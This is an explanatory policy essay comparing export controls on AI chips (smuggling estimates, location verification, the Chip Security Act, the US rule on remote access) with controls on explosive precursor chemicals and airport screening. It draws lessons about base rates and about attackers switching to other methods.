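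Most of that gap is innocent and comes from how the two sides keep records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so when a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely.

Nanos and colleagues argue from price that the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were AI servers. They consider the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server too high for anything else. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips per server, that would be about 220,000 chips.

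Licensed sales can explain only some of it. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally. Even if all of them came by this route, they would account for only $2 billion at the same price. The trade data support a claim of large-scale diversion in 2026, but on their own they fall far short of establishing 1.2 million chips. SemiAnalysis believes that servers re-exported from the United States are an even larger source, but it relies on its private data for those.

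Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Better methods of locating chips would help only with the smuggled ones, because the chips used remotely are where their owners say they are.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

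Prosecutions have covered only part of this trade. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025, involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In one of the earlier cases, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that the Justice Department valued at $160 million. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In Singapore the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is on trial and has pleaded not guilty. Court cases are the best evidence that particular chips were diverted, but they come long after the chips have been delivered.

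### How a chip's location could be checked

Several proposals would have the chip itself help establish its location. In the usual design, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, which identifies the chip.

The measurement works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip that the owner says is in southern Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. The signal could have traveled at most 400 kilometers by fiber round trip, so the chip is within about 200 kilometers. It cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a round trip from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

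A slow reply is much less informative, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer may be in Guangzhou or in Malaysia behind a congested network. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald likewise writes that timing lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away" than its owner claims. Timings from several servers narrow the area, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, and internet providers could add information about the routes that messages take.

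Location estimates are coarse but usually good enough to identify a country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location verification, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either would distinguish Malaysia from China, though a data center just across a border could be attributed to the wrong country. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

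*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have already built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. The method uses features that advanced chips already have, so Nvidia could add it by updating the chip's built-in software, or firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more cautious timeline of two to four years.

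Even a perfect check would show only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what, so a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass. The chip's reply also shows only where its key is, so the check depends on how well the chip protects that key. A disconnected chip doesn't reply, and it could be in China, in a repair shop or in a warehouse, where Nvidia says many of Megaspeed's chips were.

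Location checks are therefore most useful alongside good records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes them as an aid to an audited registry of chips. The paper relies on a separate hardware feature, which limits how chips can be networked together, to keep diverted chips out of large clusters. Location checks would probably discourage some diversion by themselves, because a distributor who has to account for missing chips takes a greater risk. But a diverted chip that failed the check would keep working unless it shut down or its maker refused it service. The main American bill on the subject does not require either.

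Nvidia has begun to apply a voluntary version. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone is reported to have imported more than that.

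### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable," of whether a chip has been diverted.

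That could mean timing messages to the chip, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits at the buyer's premises would also qualify, and that Commerce would choose between the options. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because owners who know when the inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice or surprise visits.

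The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia's representatives told him in private that tracking was feasible. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's later announcement make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for a coarse check.

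Another objection is that any such feature could let someone spy on a chip's owner or switch the chip off. The bill addresses the concern about switching chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the law must not be read as requiring a kill switch, or a geofence that disables a chip in the wrong place. The clause should make the chips easier to sell abroad. It also means a smuggled chip would keep working, and the authorities would have to find and punish whoever moved it.

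Supporters tried to attach the bill and two others to the annual defense authorization act, as Chow reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists a fourth bill, on remote access, that lawmakers were promoting in November.

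Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one the three bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the defense bill as of 5 December, so location checks were close to becoming law in the United States but were not yet required.

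### Location checks and detection agents

Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying at the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged." The 1991 treaty took much the same approach to plastic explosives. Both measures rely on manufacturers to mark new goods, so they don't cover existing stock.

Old stocks of chips are easier to modify than old stocks of explosives. Explosia could not add a marker to the Semtex already in Libya's stores, but Nvidia could offer a firmware update for H100s it sold years ago. Cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia would have a reason to install it. Someone who already holds smuggled chips would have no reason to, so the update would mostly help clear honest owners of suspicion.

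The detection agent is also more robust than the chip measure in that it doesn't depend on the holder's cooperation. It gives off vapor whether or not the person carrying the explosive wants it to, and it has the advantage of airport checkpoints where somebody is scanning for it. A chip can respond only if it is connected and running the right software.

Chips have, or could have, better records than explosives. A screener learns very little when a scanner finds no marker in a suitcase. But if Nvidia knows it sold a particular chip to a company in Malaysia, and that chip has not responded to a check for a month, an inspector has a serial number, a buyer and an address to visit. A single unresponsive chip may be broken, but several thousand from the same customer would justify a visit, and a supplier could refuse to ship any more until someone explained where they were.

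## How can controls catch rare misuse among millions of legitimate users?

Farmers use so much fertilizer that a bomber's supply would not stand out in anyone's records, whereas several thousand missing AI chips would stand out in Nvidia's. A representative of the fertilizer company Yara told a National Academies committee that the United States imports 75,000 metric tons a year of calcium ammonium nitrate, one of the less common chemicals in the committee's top-priority group. The committee estimated that this was enough for about 12,000 bombs the size of the one in Oklahoma City.

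One such bomb would therefore take about 0.008% of a year's imports. Even if an auditor traced every shipment in the country and the totals agreed to within 1%, the unexplained remainder could supply 120 truck bombs. A bomb that a person can carry needs many orders of magnitude less material than the commercial supply chain contains, so the committee did not discuss national quantities in detail.

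### The fertilizer that crossed into Afghanistan

The same chemical was a main ingredient of the roadside bombs that insurgents used against foreign troops in Afghanistan, and most of it came from Pakistan. According to the National Academies, 0.1% of Pakistan's 2012 output of the fertilizer was enough to meet the insurgents' needs, so controls that kept 99.9% of it with legitimate users could still have left the insurgents fully supplied.

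Having a single producer didn't prevent this. Pakistan's only maker of calcium ammonium nitrate was the Fatima Group, which produced it at two plants. American officials knew the company and pressed it for years. Afghanistan had banned ammonium nitrate fertilizers, including this one, in 2010, but Pakistani farmers kept buying it legally. Fatima later agreed to limit sales in the border provinces and to work on a version harder to turn into a bomb.

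It is hard to tell how much these steps achieved, because insurgents were also switching to other chemicals and foreign troops were starting to leave. Having only one producer made it easy to find someone to negotiate with, but it did not help anyone find the one bag in a thousand that was diverted after a dealer had sold it. Changing the product was the only step that did not require finding that bag.

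### Four tools for the shop counter

Companies generally know where their bulk shipments went because they need the paperwork for their own accounts. Records are poorest for the final sale, to the person who will use the chemical, especially when that person pays cash for an unregulated product. Online sales add to the difficulty because the seller never meets the buyer. Kits for exploding targets, which are used in shooting practice, are on sale with ammonium nitrate in them, although no American producer sells the chemical to the targets' makers. The National Academies could not explain this gap.

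The committee therefore recommended concentrating on retail sales, and set out four ways to do it:

| Tool | What an honest private buyer has to do | What the tool depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Go without, or use a weaker product | A workable line between private and professional buyers |
| License | Apply in advance, show a need and pass a background check | Something in the applicant's past that a check can reveal |
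| Purchase registry | Show photo identification and sign | Officials who search the records in time |
| Reporting and outreach | Usually nothing | Staff who recognize a suspicious order |

The committee called the last of these "business as usual plus" because it adds training and reporting to existing rules without restricting buyers further. The other three could also give sellers the right to refuse a suspicious sale.

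Licenses, registries and reporting catch different people. Licensing helps stop buyers with criminal records but does almost nothing about those unknown to the police. A registry seldom stops a purchase, but investigators can use it to get a list of names after a tip or an attack. Reporting hardly burdens honest customers and can work before an attack, but only if the buyer does something odd in front of someone trained to notice.

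The committee found little evidence about how well any existing American measure worked. It did not recommend an option, and asked for a fuller analysis of costs and benefits before the government chose one. To avoid disrupting trade, it limited its own assessment of new controls to those on noncommercial buyers. Such controls would leave most of the trade alone, but they depend on distinguishing commercial buyers from people who only claim to be commercial buyers.

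### How the European Union combines them

Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, combines most of these tools. It replaced a weaker regulation that took effect in 2014.

The law has two lists. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use products that contain more than a set concentration of any chemical on the restricted list, which had nine entries when the law passed. Member states may license private buyers for some of these chemicals, up to a higher concentration. When reviewing an application, the authority must consider the person's need, whether a weaker product would do, how the person will store the chemical, and any criminal record. The second list covers chemicals so widely used every day that a ban would be impractical, such as acetone, which people buy as nail polish remover. Anyone may buy these, but sellers must watch for suspicious orders.

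Sellers must report a suspicious transaction involving a chemical on either list within 24 hours, and a significant theft or loss within 24 hours of noticing it. Online marketplaces also have reporting duties. The older regulation let countries register private purchases of a few chemicals instead of banning them, but the 2019 law dropped that option.

Professional users, including part-time farmers, may still buy restricted chemicals if they need them for their work. The seller must ask for proof of identity, the business's name, address, tax number and line of work, and the intended use. The seller keeps the answers for 18 months, which creates a sort of registry of professional customers. Sellers can also use the answers to judge whether an order makes sense. For example, they would have reason to question a bookkeeper who orders a pool chemical, but not a pool-cleaning company.

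A tax number shows that a business exists, but it is little evidence of what the owner will do with the delivery. The shop assistant who has to decide whether to make the sale has no expertise in chemistry or criminal investigation.

In 2018, the European Commission concluded that the older regulation had helped reduce the threat but that criminals could still obtain precursors. Differences between national systems made things awkward for companies that sold across borders, and sellers had trouble telling professionals from the public. The 2019 law's questions for business customers were a response to that last problem. The National Academies had similarly concluded from early European evidence that fewer precursors were on the market, authorities could better investigate suspicious incidents, and industry and users had experienced some adverse effects.

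None of these findings shows that the rules prevented any specific number of attacks. A smaller supply on the market may only mean that hobbyists lost access. The 2019 law gave the Commission until February 2026 to evaluate the new system, and requires member states to count reports, thefts and license applications every year. Those counts measure how much the system is used, but reports of suspicious transactions could rise because there are more attackers or because shopkeepers have become more alert or more nervous.

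### Five billion trips and fifty attackers

Aviation security is the clearest example of this problem because it screens everyone. In the example that follows, the number of trips is roughly the yearly total for the world's airlines, and the other numbers are illustrative.

Suppose passengers make 5 billion trips, and the passenger is an attacker on 50 of them. A scanner detects 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Both rates are very good, and real checkpoints did far worse at detection in leaked test results.

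- Attackers flagged: 50 × 0.99, or about 50.
- Innocent passengers flagged: 5 billion × 0.001, or about 5 million.
- Chance that a flagged passenger is an attacker: about 1 in 100,000.

A flagged passenger is 990 times as likely to be an attacker as one who has not yet been scanned, but the chance for an unscanned passenger is only 1 in 100 million. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the thing sought is rare enough, nearly all the alarms from even an excellent test are false.

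Airports can tolerate this many false alarms because clearing an innocent person takes little time. If a bag search takes two minutes, 5 million searches take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 people, which is very little when spread across the world. If each alarm instead led to a ten-hour police investigation, the work would occupy 25,000 investigators for a year, and nearly all of them would investigate only innocent travelers.

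The bag search is also a second test. If it were as accurate as the scanner and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 5,000 innocent people and 49 attackers under suspicion, or about one attacker per 100 people. A third such test would leave about five innocent people. In practice the improvement is smaller, because real tests tend to make related mistakes. The person who opens the bag may misjudge the same objects as the scanner. Several cheap checks in a row can still separate attackers from innocent people better than any one of them could alone.

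Exempting low-risk people does little to improve the odds that a flagged person is a real threat. The American PreCheck program gives travelers who have passed a background check a lighter inspection. If a similar program safely removed half of all passengers from the example, the odds that a flagged passenger is a real threat would improve only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. The program would save a good deal of time in line, which is a reasonable purpose, but a rule has to remove nearly everyone to change the odds by much.

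Reports of chemical purchases have the same problem, but no check as easy as a bag search can resolve them. Before the Oslo bombing of 2011, Norway's security service received a customs list of a few dozen people who had bought from a chemical supplier in Poland. The bomber was on it for a purchase worth about 120 kroner, or some 20 dollars. The service did not follow it up in time. The failure is easier to see in hindsight. Although this list was short, agencies receive many such lists, and a purchase that small is weak evidence about any one person.

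### Is a cloud customer a fertilizer buyer or a passenger?

Companies that rent out AI chips, like fertilizer sellers, offer something with many honest uses and don't know what their customers plan to do with it. The basic remedy in both trades is to check the customer. Banks also make such checks, under the name "know your customer," and their experience suggests that the volume of reports could become a problem. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks report so many customers because they risk a penalty if they fail to report a criminal and risk little if they report an honest customer.

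But a fertilizer seller can't track a bag after it leaves the shop, whereas a cloud company keeps the chips in its own building and deals with the customer throughout the rental. It knows how many chips the customer uses, for how long, how they are connected, and who pays. A large training run is quite distinctive because thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly for weeks.

This gives the company something like an airport's series of checks, whereas a fertilizer seller gets only one chance to check a buyer. The company can check identity when the customer signs up, payment in the first month, and the pattern of use after that. If the pattern doesn't match the stated purpose, the company can ask for an explanation.

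The company can also cut the customer off, whereas no one can cut off a farmer who already has the fertilizer. Suspension is reversible, so an honest customer suspended by mistake loses time but does not get a criminal record. Even a day's suspension could still be serious for a hospital or small business that depends on the service. Suspension also does not undo finished work, and a customer who has already trained a model and downloaded the weights no longer needs the account.

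Cloud customers expect their data to stay private, and many encrypt it, so the cloud company usually sees how much computing they use and in what pattern, but not its content. A server running a downloaded model for a criminal would look much like one running the same model for an insurance office. A company that sells access to its own model can detect misuse more easily because it handles the questions and answers. Its software can inspect every request, much as airport checkpoints screen every passenger.

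The number of customers to check matters more than any of this. Suppose, again for illustration, that 3,000 customers worldwide rent enough chips to train a serious model, and that 10 of them are hiding who they are or what they are doing. A mediocre check that catches 90% of the dishonest customers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 9 correct alarms and about 150 false ones, so about one flagged customer in 18 would be dishonest. That is far better than the airport scanner's 1 in 100,000, despite a much worse test, because there are 3,000 customers to check rather than 5 billion. A small team could investigate all 159 flagged customers by hand.

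The US government has been moving toward such checks for some years. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but the administration left office a year later without finishing the rule. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) added customer checks to certain chip export licenses. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use. The applicant must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

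### The American rule on remote access

Those duties applied to people who needed a license anyway, and renting computing power did not in itself require one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, took the position in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Megaspeed built a business on these rentals, with data centers across Southeast Asia and large Chinese technology companies as customers.

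A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Rather than regulating rental directly, the rule requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from certain countries. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

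"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of around 36,000 each.

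A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is too long for a developer who wants to keep up with the leaders. But the same chips could run more than 20 copies of a model that needs 32 chips, or about 95 copies of one that needs eight. They would draw a little under a megawatt, too little for satellite images to be much use, so enforcement has to rely on records. The data center has excellent records of how many chips each customer rents because it uses them for billing.

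The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Otherwise, the count would depend on how an operator divided its facilities. Morrison Foerster expects how to calculate the total to be a main subject of industry comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit if the data center had to add them together, but each would be far below it if counted separately.

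The rule uses a headquarters test. It covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese wherever its staff work. Guidance from BIS (2026) in May had already applied this test to licenses for the chips themselves.

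Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also applies after the chips are sold, so a data center that bought them for local customers needs a license before later renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the suppliers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, a large and fairly harmless use. It formally ends an earlier set of controls that covered model weights but was never enforced.

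A data center operator's hardest duty is probably finding out who owns its customers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule calls for "robust due diligence," including on indirect ownership. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also reports that overseas data centers with customers from the listed countries must identify their end users. The billing system records the number of chips, but a customer's ultimate parent may own it through several holding companies in places that publish nothing about shareholders.

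### Objections to the rule

China objected within a day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that Washington was interfering in Chinese companies' trade with foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or its ruling party, and their government has an interest in cheap access to chips.

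The complaint about jurisdiction still has some merit. A Malaysian data center and its Chinese customer may both be outside the United States, which claims authority to regulate their business based on the origin of the chips. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one does not. It also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. By contrast, European precursor rules bind sellers inside the European Union, and the plastic explosives treaty binds states that chose to join it. Malaysia did not choose this rule, and its cooperation would help enforce it.

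Lawyers have raised narrower problems. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier data center deals with Chinese companies were lawful, which matters to operators who relied on the position BIS had held since 2009. BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, which agencies tend to do only in emergencies.

BIS normally drafts such rules and sends them to other departments, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology at the State Department, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end." That could affect enforcement, because BIS now has to process licenses under a rule it apparently did not want.

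Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued for looser controls, saying that American companies competing abroad help hold back Chinese rivals. If Chinese customers can't rent Nvidia chips, more of them will buy Huawei's. The strength of that argument depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and American officials estimated that it could make few in 2025.

For a comparison with bombing, though, the rule's most important limit is that it is meant to stop companies from rival states from training advanced models. A headquarters test suits that purpose well, because few large companies can hide their headquarters for long, but it would do little against a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a legally recognized religious organization based in Japan, so under this rule it could have rented as many chips as it could pay for.

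The rule also avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't try to identify bad intentions. Above the threshold, a Chinese online retailer and a Chinese weapons laboratory both need a licensed supplier, unless the exemption for recommendation systems applies. The European ban on private purchases likewise blocks amateur chemists along with bombers. Rules about categories are easier to apply than judgments about people, but they burden every honest member of the category. In Europe, those people mostly lose a hobby or use a weaker cleaning product, whereas Chinese companies lose access to one of their industry's main inputs, and their government can retaliate.

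### What share of the world's chips does misuse need?

The fertilizer figures compared one bomb with the total supply, and a similar comparison is possible for chips. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The stock has grown a great deal since, so the shares below are now too high, but the comparison between the rows doesn't depend on the total.

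| Use | H100s or equivalent | Share of 15 million | How many such sets the stock contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model, large run | 100,000 | 0.7% | 150 |
| Training a leading model, low end | 10,000 | 0.07% | 1,500 |
| Threshold of the remote-access rule | 760 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| Running one copy of a large downloaded model | 32 | 0.0002% | 470,000 |
| Running one copy of a smaller one | 8 | 0.00005% | 1.9 million |

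A bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City would take a small share of a year's American imports of calcium ammonium nitrate. A large training run takes a share of the world's chips about 80 times as large, while running a downloaded model on 32 chips takes a share about 40 times smaller than the bomb's. These comparisons are rough, because they set a world stock of chips against one country's imports in a single year. By volume, at least, they still suggest that fertilizer is harder to police than training but easier to police than running a finished model.

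The last column may be the more useful one for a regulator. If every AI chip in the world were in a cluster of 100,000, there would be 150 clusters, few enough for an inspector to know each one. The actual number is lower because many chips are in smaller sites. Nobody could know all 470,000 sets of 32 chips, most of which are used for customer service and computer code.

A government could in principle lower the threshold for customer checks at cloud companies from 760 chips to 32, or to eight, and require a check on everyone who rents a single large server. The companies would then face a problem similar to airport screening, with a vast number of honest customers for each dangerous one, but they could not clear a suspect by opening a bag. They would have to find out what an encrypted server was doing, or ask the customer and decide whether to believe the answer. The checks would also not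 cover someone who owns eight chips and keeps them in an office.

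## What happens when people switch to something else?

Someone who fails a customer check when renting chips can try to buy a server instead. How much switching weakens a control depends on how good the alternatives are and how long people take to find them.

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which bombed Northern Ireland and England in its campaign against British rule, switched explosives several times over about 20 years. Its history shows roughly how long each switch took.

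### From dynamite to fertilizer

According to the National Academies, the IRA's bombing campaign began around 1971 with dynamite stolen from quarries and mines. The government tightened controls on dynamite, and the IRA turned to sodium chlorate, a weed killer. The government then made manufacturers dilute it, and the IRA moved on to ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that many farms in Northern Ireland kept in large quantities.

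In 1972 a new law banned the possession of ammonium nitrate fertilizers with more than 27.5% nitrogen by mass. Farmers switched to calcium ammonium nitrate, which the authorities had tested and found did not work as an ingredient of the IRA's usual explosive. The IRA soon found a laborious way around the limit, but did not find an easy one until 1991. Between 1992 and 1996 it used the replacement fertilizer in four major bombings, three in London and one in Manchester. The largest of these bombs weighed about 4,000 pounds, nearly as much as the Oklahoma City bomb.

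On these dates, the IRA moved from dynamite to weed killer to fertilizer in a year or two, but the 1972 limit hampered it for nearly two decades. This is probably because weed killer and ordinary fertilizer were ready substitutes, while the new fertilizer was just as easy to obtain but took technical work to make useful.

What people switch to also depends on what else they can buy. The United States tightened its dynamite controls in the same period, after bombings by groups such as the Weather Underground, and American bombers switched to black powder and smokeless powder. Those powders were not accessible in Britain, so the IRA responded to a similar control by turning to farm supplies.

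Bombs made from fertilizer tended to be larger than the earlier ones, and too heavy to deliver without a vehicle. The National Academies conclude that the controls on dynamite and weed killer led the IRA to develop the vehicle bomb. That is hard to prove from the order of events, because an organization that wanted to wreck city centers might have started using vehicles anyway. Vehicle bombs also existed long before these controls. Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003) mentions one in a horse-drawn carriage that killed 34 people on Wall Street in 1920. Still, restricting small, convenient explosives while leaving large, clumsy ones available may well lead to fewer but worse attacks.

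### Who could still make a bomb

The 1972 limit made bomb-making slower and, according to the National Academies, "removed the least-adept bomb makers from the picture." Some of the material the authorities seized was weaker than the fertilizer the bomb makers had started with. Each new control adds a difficulty, so fewer people succeed.

The benefit of forcing attackers to switch to a harder method depends on who they are. The IRA had specialists and plenty of time, and a few capable people could supply everyone else. A lone attacker has to do every step himself, so a difficulty that only slowed the IRA might have stopped him. This is a good argument for imperfect controls, but a weak one where a single skilled group causes most of the harm.

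The Taliban later faced the same obstacle in Afghanistan, where their fertilizer came mostly from Pakistan, and got past it in years rather than decades. They may have solved the problem themselves under the pressure of a war, or they may have learned methods that others had already worked out. Bomb-making techniques do spread. The National Academies describe one type of homemade explosive that emerged in Pakistan and then appeared in Jordan, Britain, Germany and the United States. If the Taliban had such help, the 19 years were a one-time benefit to Britain.

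### Why control many chemicals at once?

The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) drew on Northern Ireland's experience to recommend that governments consider strategies that cover many chemicals instead of one. It judged that a program for ammonium nitrate alone, such as the one Congress had ordered, could not adequately reduce the threat, because bombers had alternatives and had shown they would use them.

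The committee ranked its 28 chemicals by three criteria with equal weight:

- whether the chemical suits bombs carried by vehicles, by people or both
- whether bombers have used it before
- whether it can serve in a bomb's main charge without depending on other specific chemicals

Chemicals that met all three went into the top group of ten. The committee made an exception for one commercial product with no history of use in bombs, because it strongly believed that bombers might switch to it. A list based only on past attacks would always lag behind bombers' switches to new chemicals. The committee also warned that chemicals in the lower groups could become a priority at any time, so governments would have to keep revising the list.

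The committee left out some materials because they were too common to control. It also left out one widely used solvent, reasoning that controlling the ingredient it has to be combined with would be enough. A government needs to control at least one item on each practical route to a bomb, and it can choose the item with the fewest honest buyers.

Even a complete list would not stop people from switching to another kind of violence. The committee pointed to attacks with knives, guns and vehicles in the United States and Europe. It had little data on how often a thwarted bomber turns to one of these. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of switching for airport security.

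### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings then became much rarer, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But Landes studied only hijackings, and a group that gave up on airliners might have taken hostages elsewhere.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such switches. They used quarterly counts of several kinds of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988, and a method called vector autoregression, which predicts each kind of attack from the recent history of all of them. To this they added a term for each policy. For hijackings, a simplified version looks like this:

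hijackings this quarter = a + b × (hijackings last quarter) + c × (kidnappings last quarter) + d × M

Here M is 0 before metal detectors were introduced and 1 afterwards, so d is their immediate effect. If d is negative in the equation for hijackings and positive in the separate equation for kidnappings, attackers appear to have switched from hijacking to kidnapping.

The effect also builds up over time, because fewer hijackings in one quarter predict fewer in the next. Suppose that d is −3, b is 0.5 and kidnappings don't affect hijackings. Compared with having no policy, there are then 3 fewer hijackings in the first quarter, 4.5 fewer in the second, and eventually 6 fewer each quarter.

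Enders and Sandler evaluated six policies, including these three:

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, seizures of buildings with hostages, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies (long run) | Seizures of buildings with hostages | Assassinations |
| President Reagan's "get tough" laws of 1984 and raid on Libya in 1986 | No noticeable long-term effect | No noticeable long-term effect |

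The fall in incidents involving diplomats shows that a policy can have a useful side effect. Enders and Sandler call kinds of attack that rise and fall together "complements," and they found strong evidence of both complements and substitutes.

An earlier paper, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), similarly found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking. It found no effect of international agreements on terrorism.

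The best summary of how much attackers switch to other methods is a 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley, described in CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of program evaluations. The review pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Both changes were statistically significant, but the effect on all attacks combined was not.

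If those averages are right, terrorists replaced nearly every hijacking with another attack. But four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are far from five independent tests. Other things also changed in 1973. That February, the United States and Cuba, where many hijackers had been heading, agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, which would have reduced hijackings even without metal detectors.

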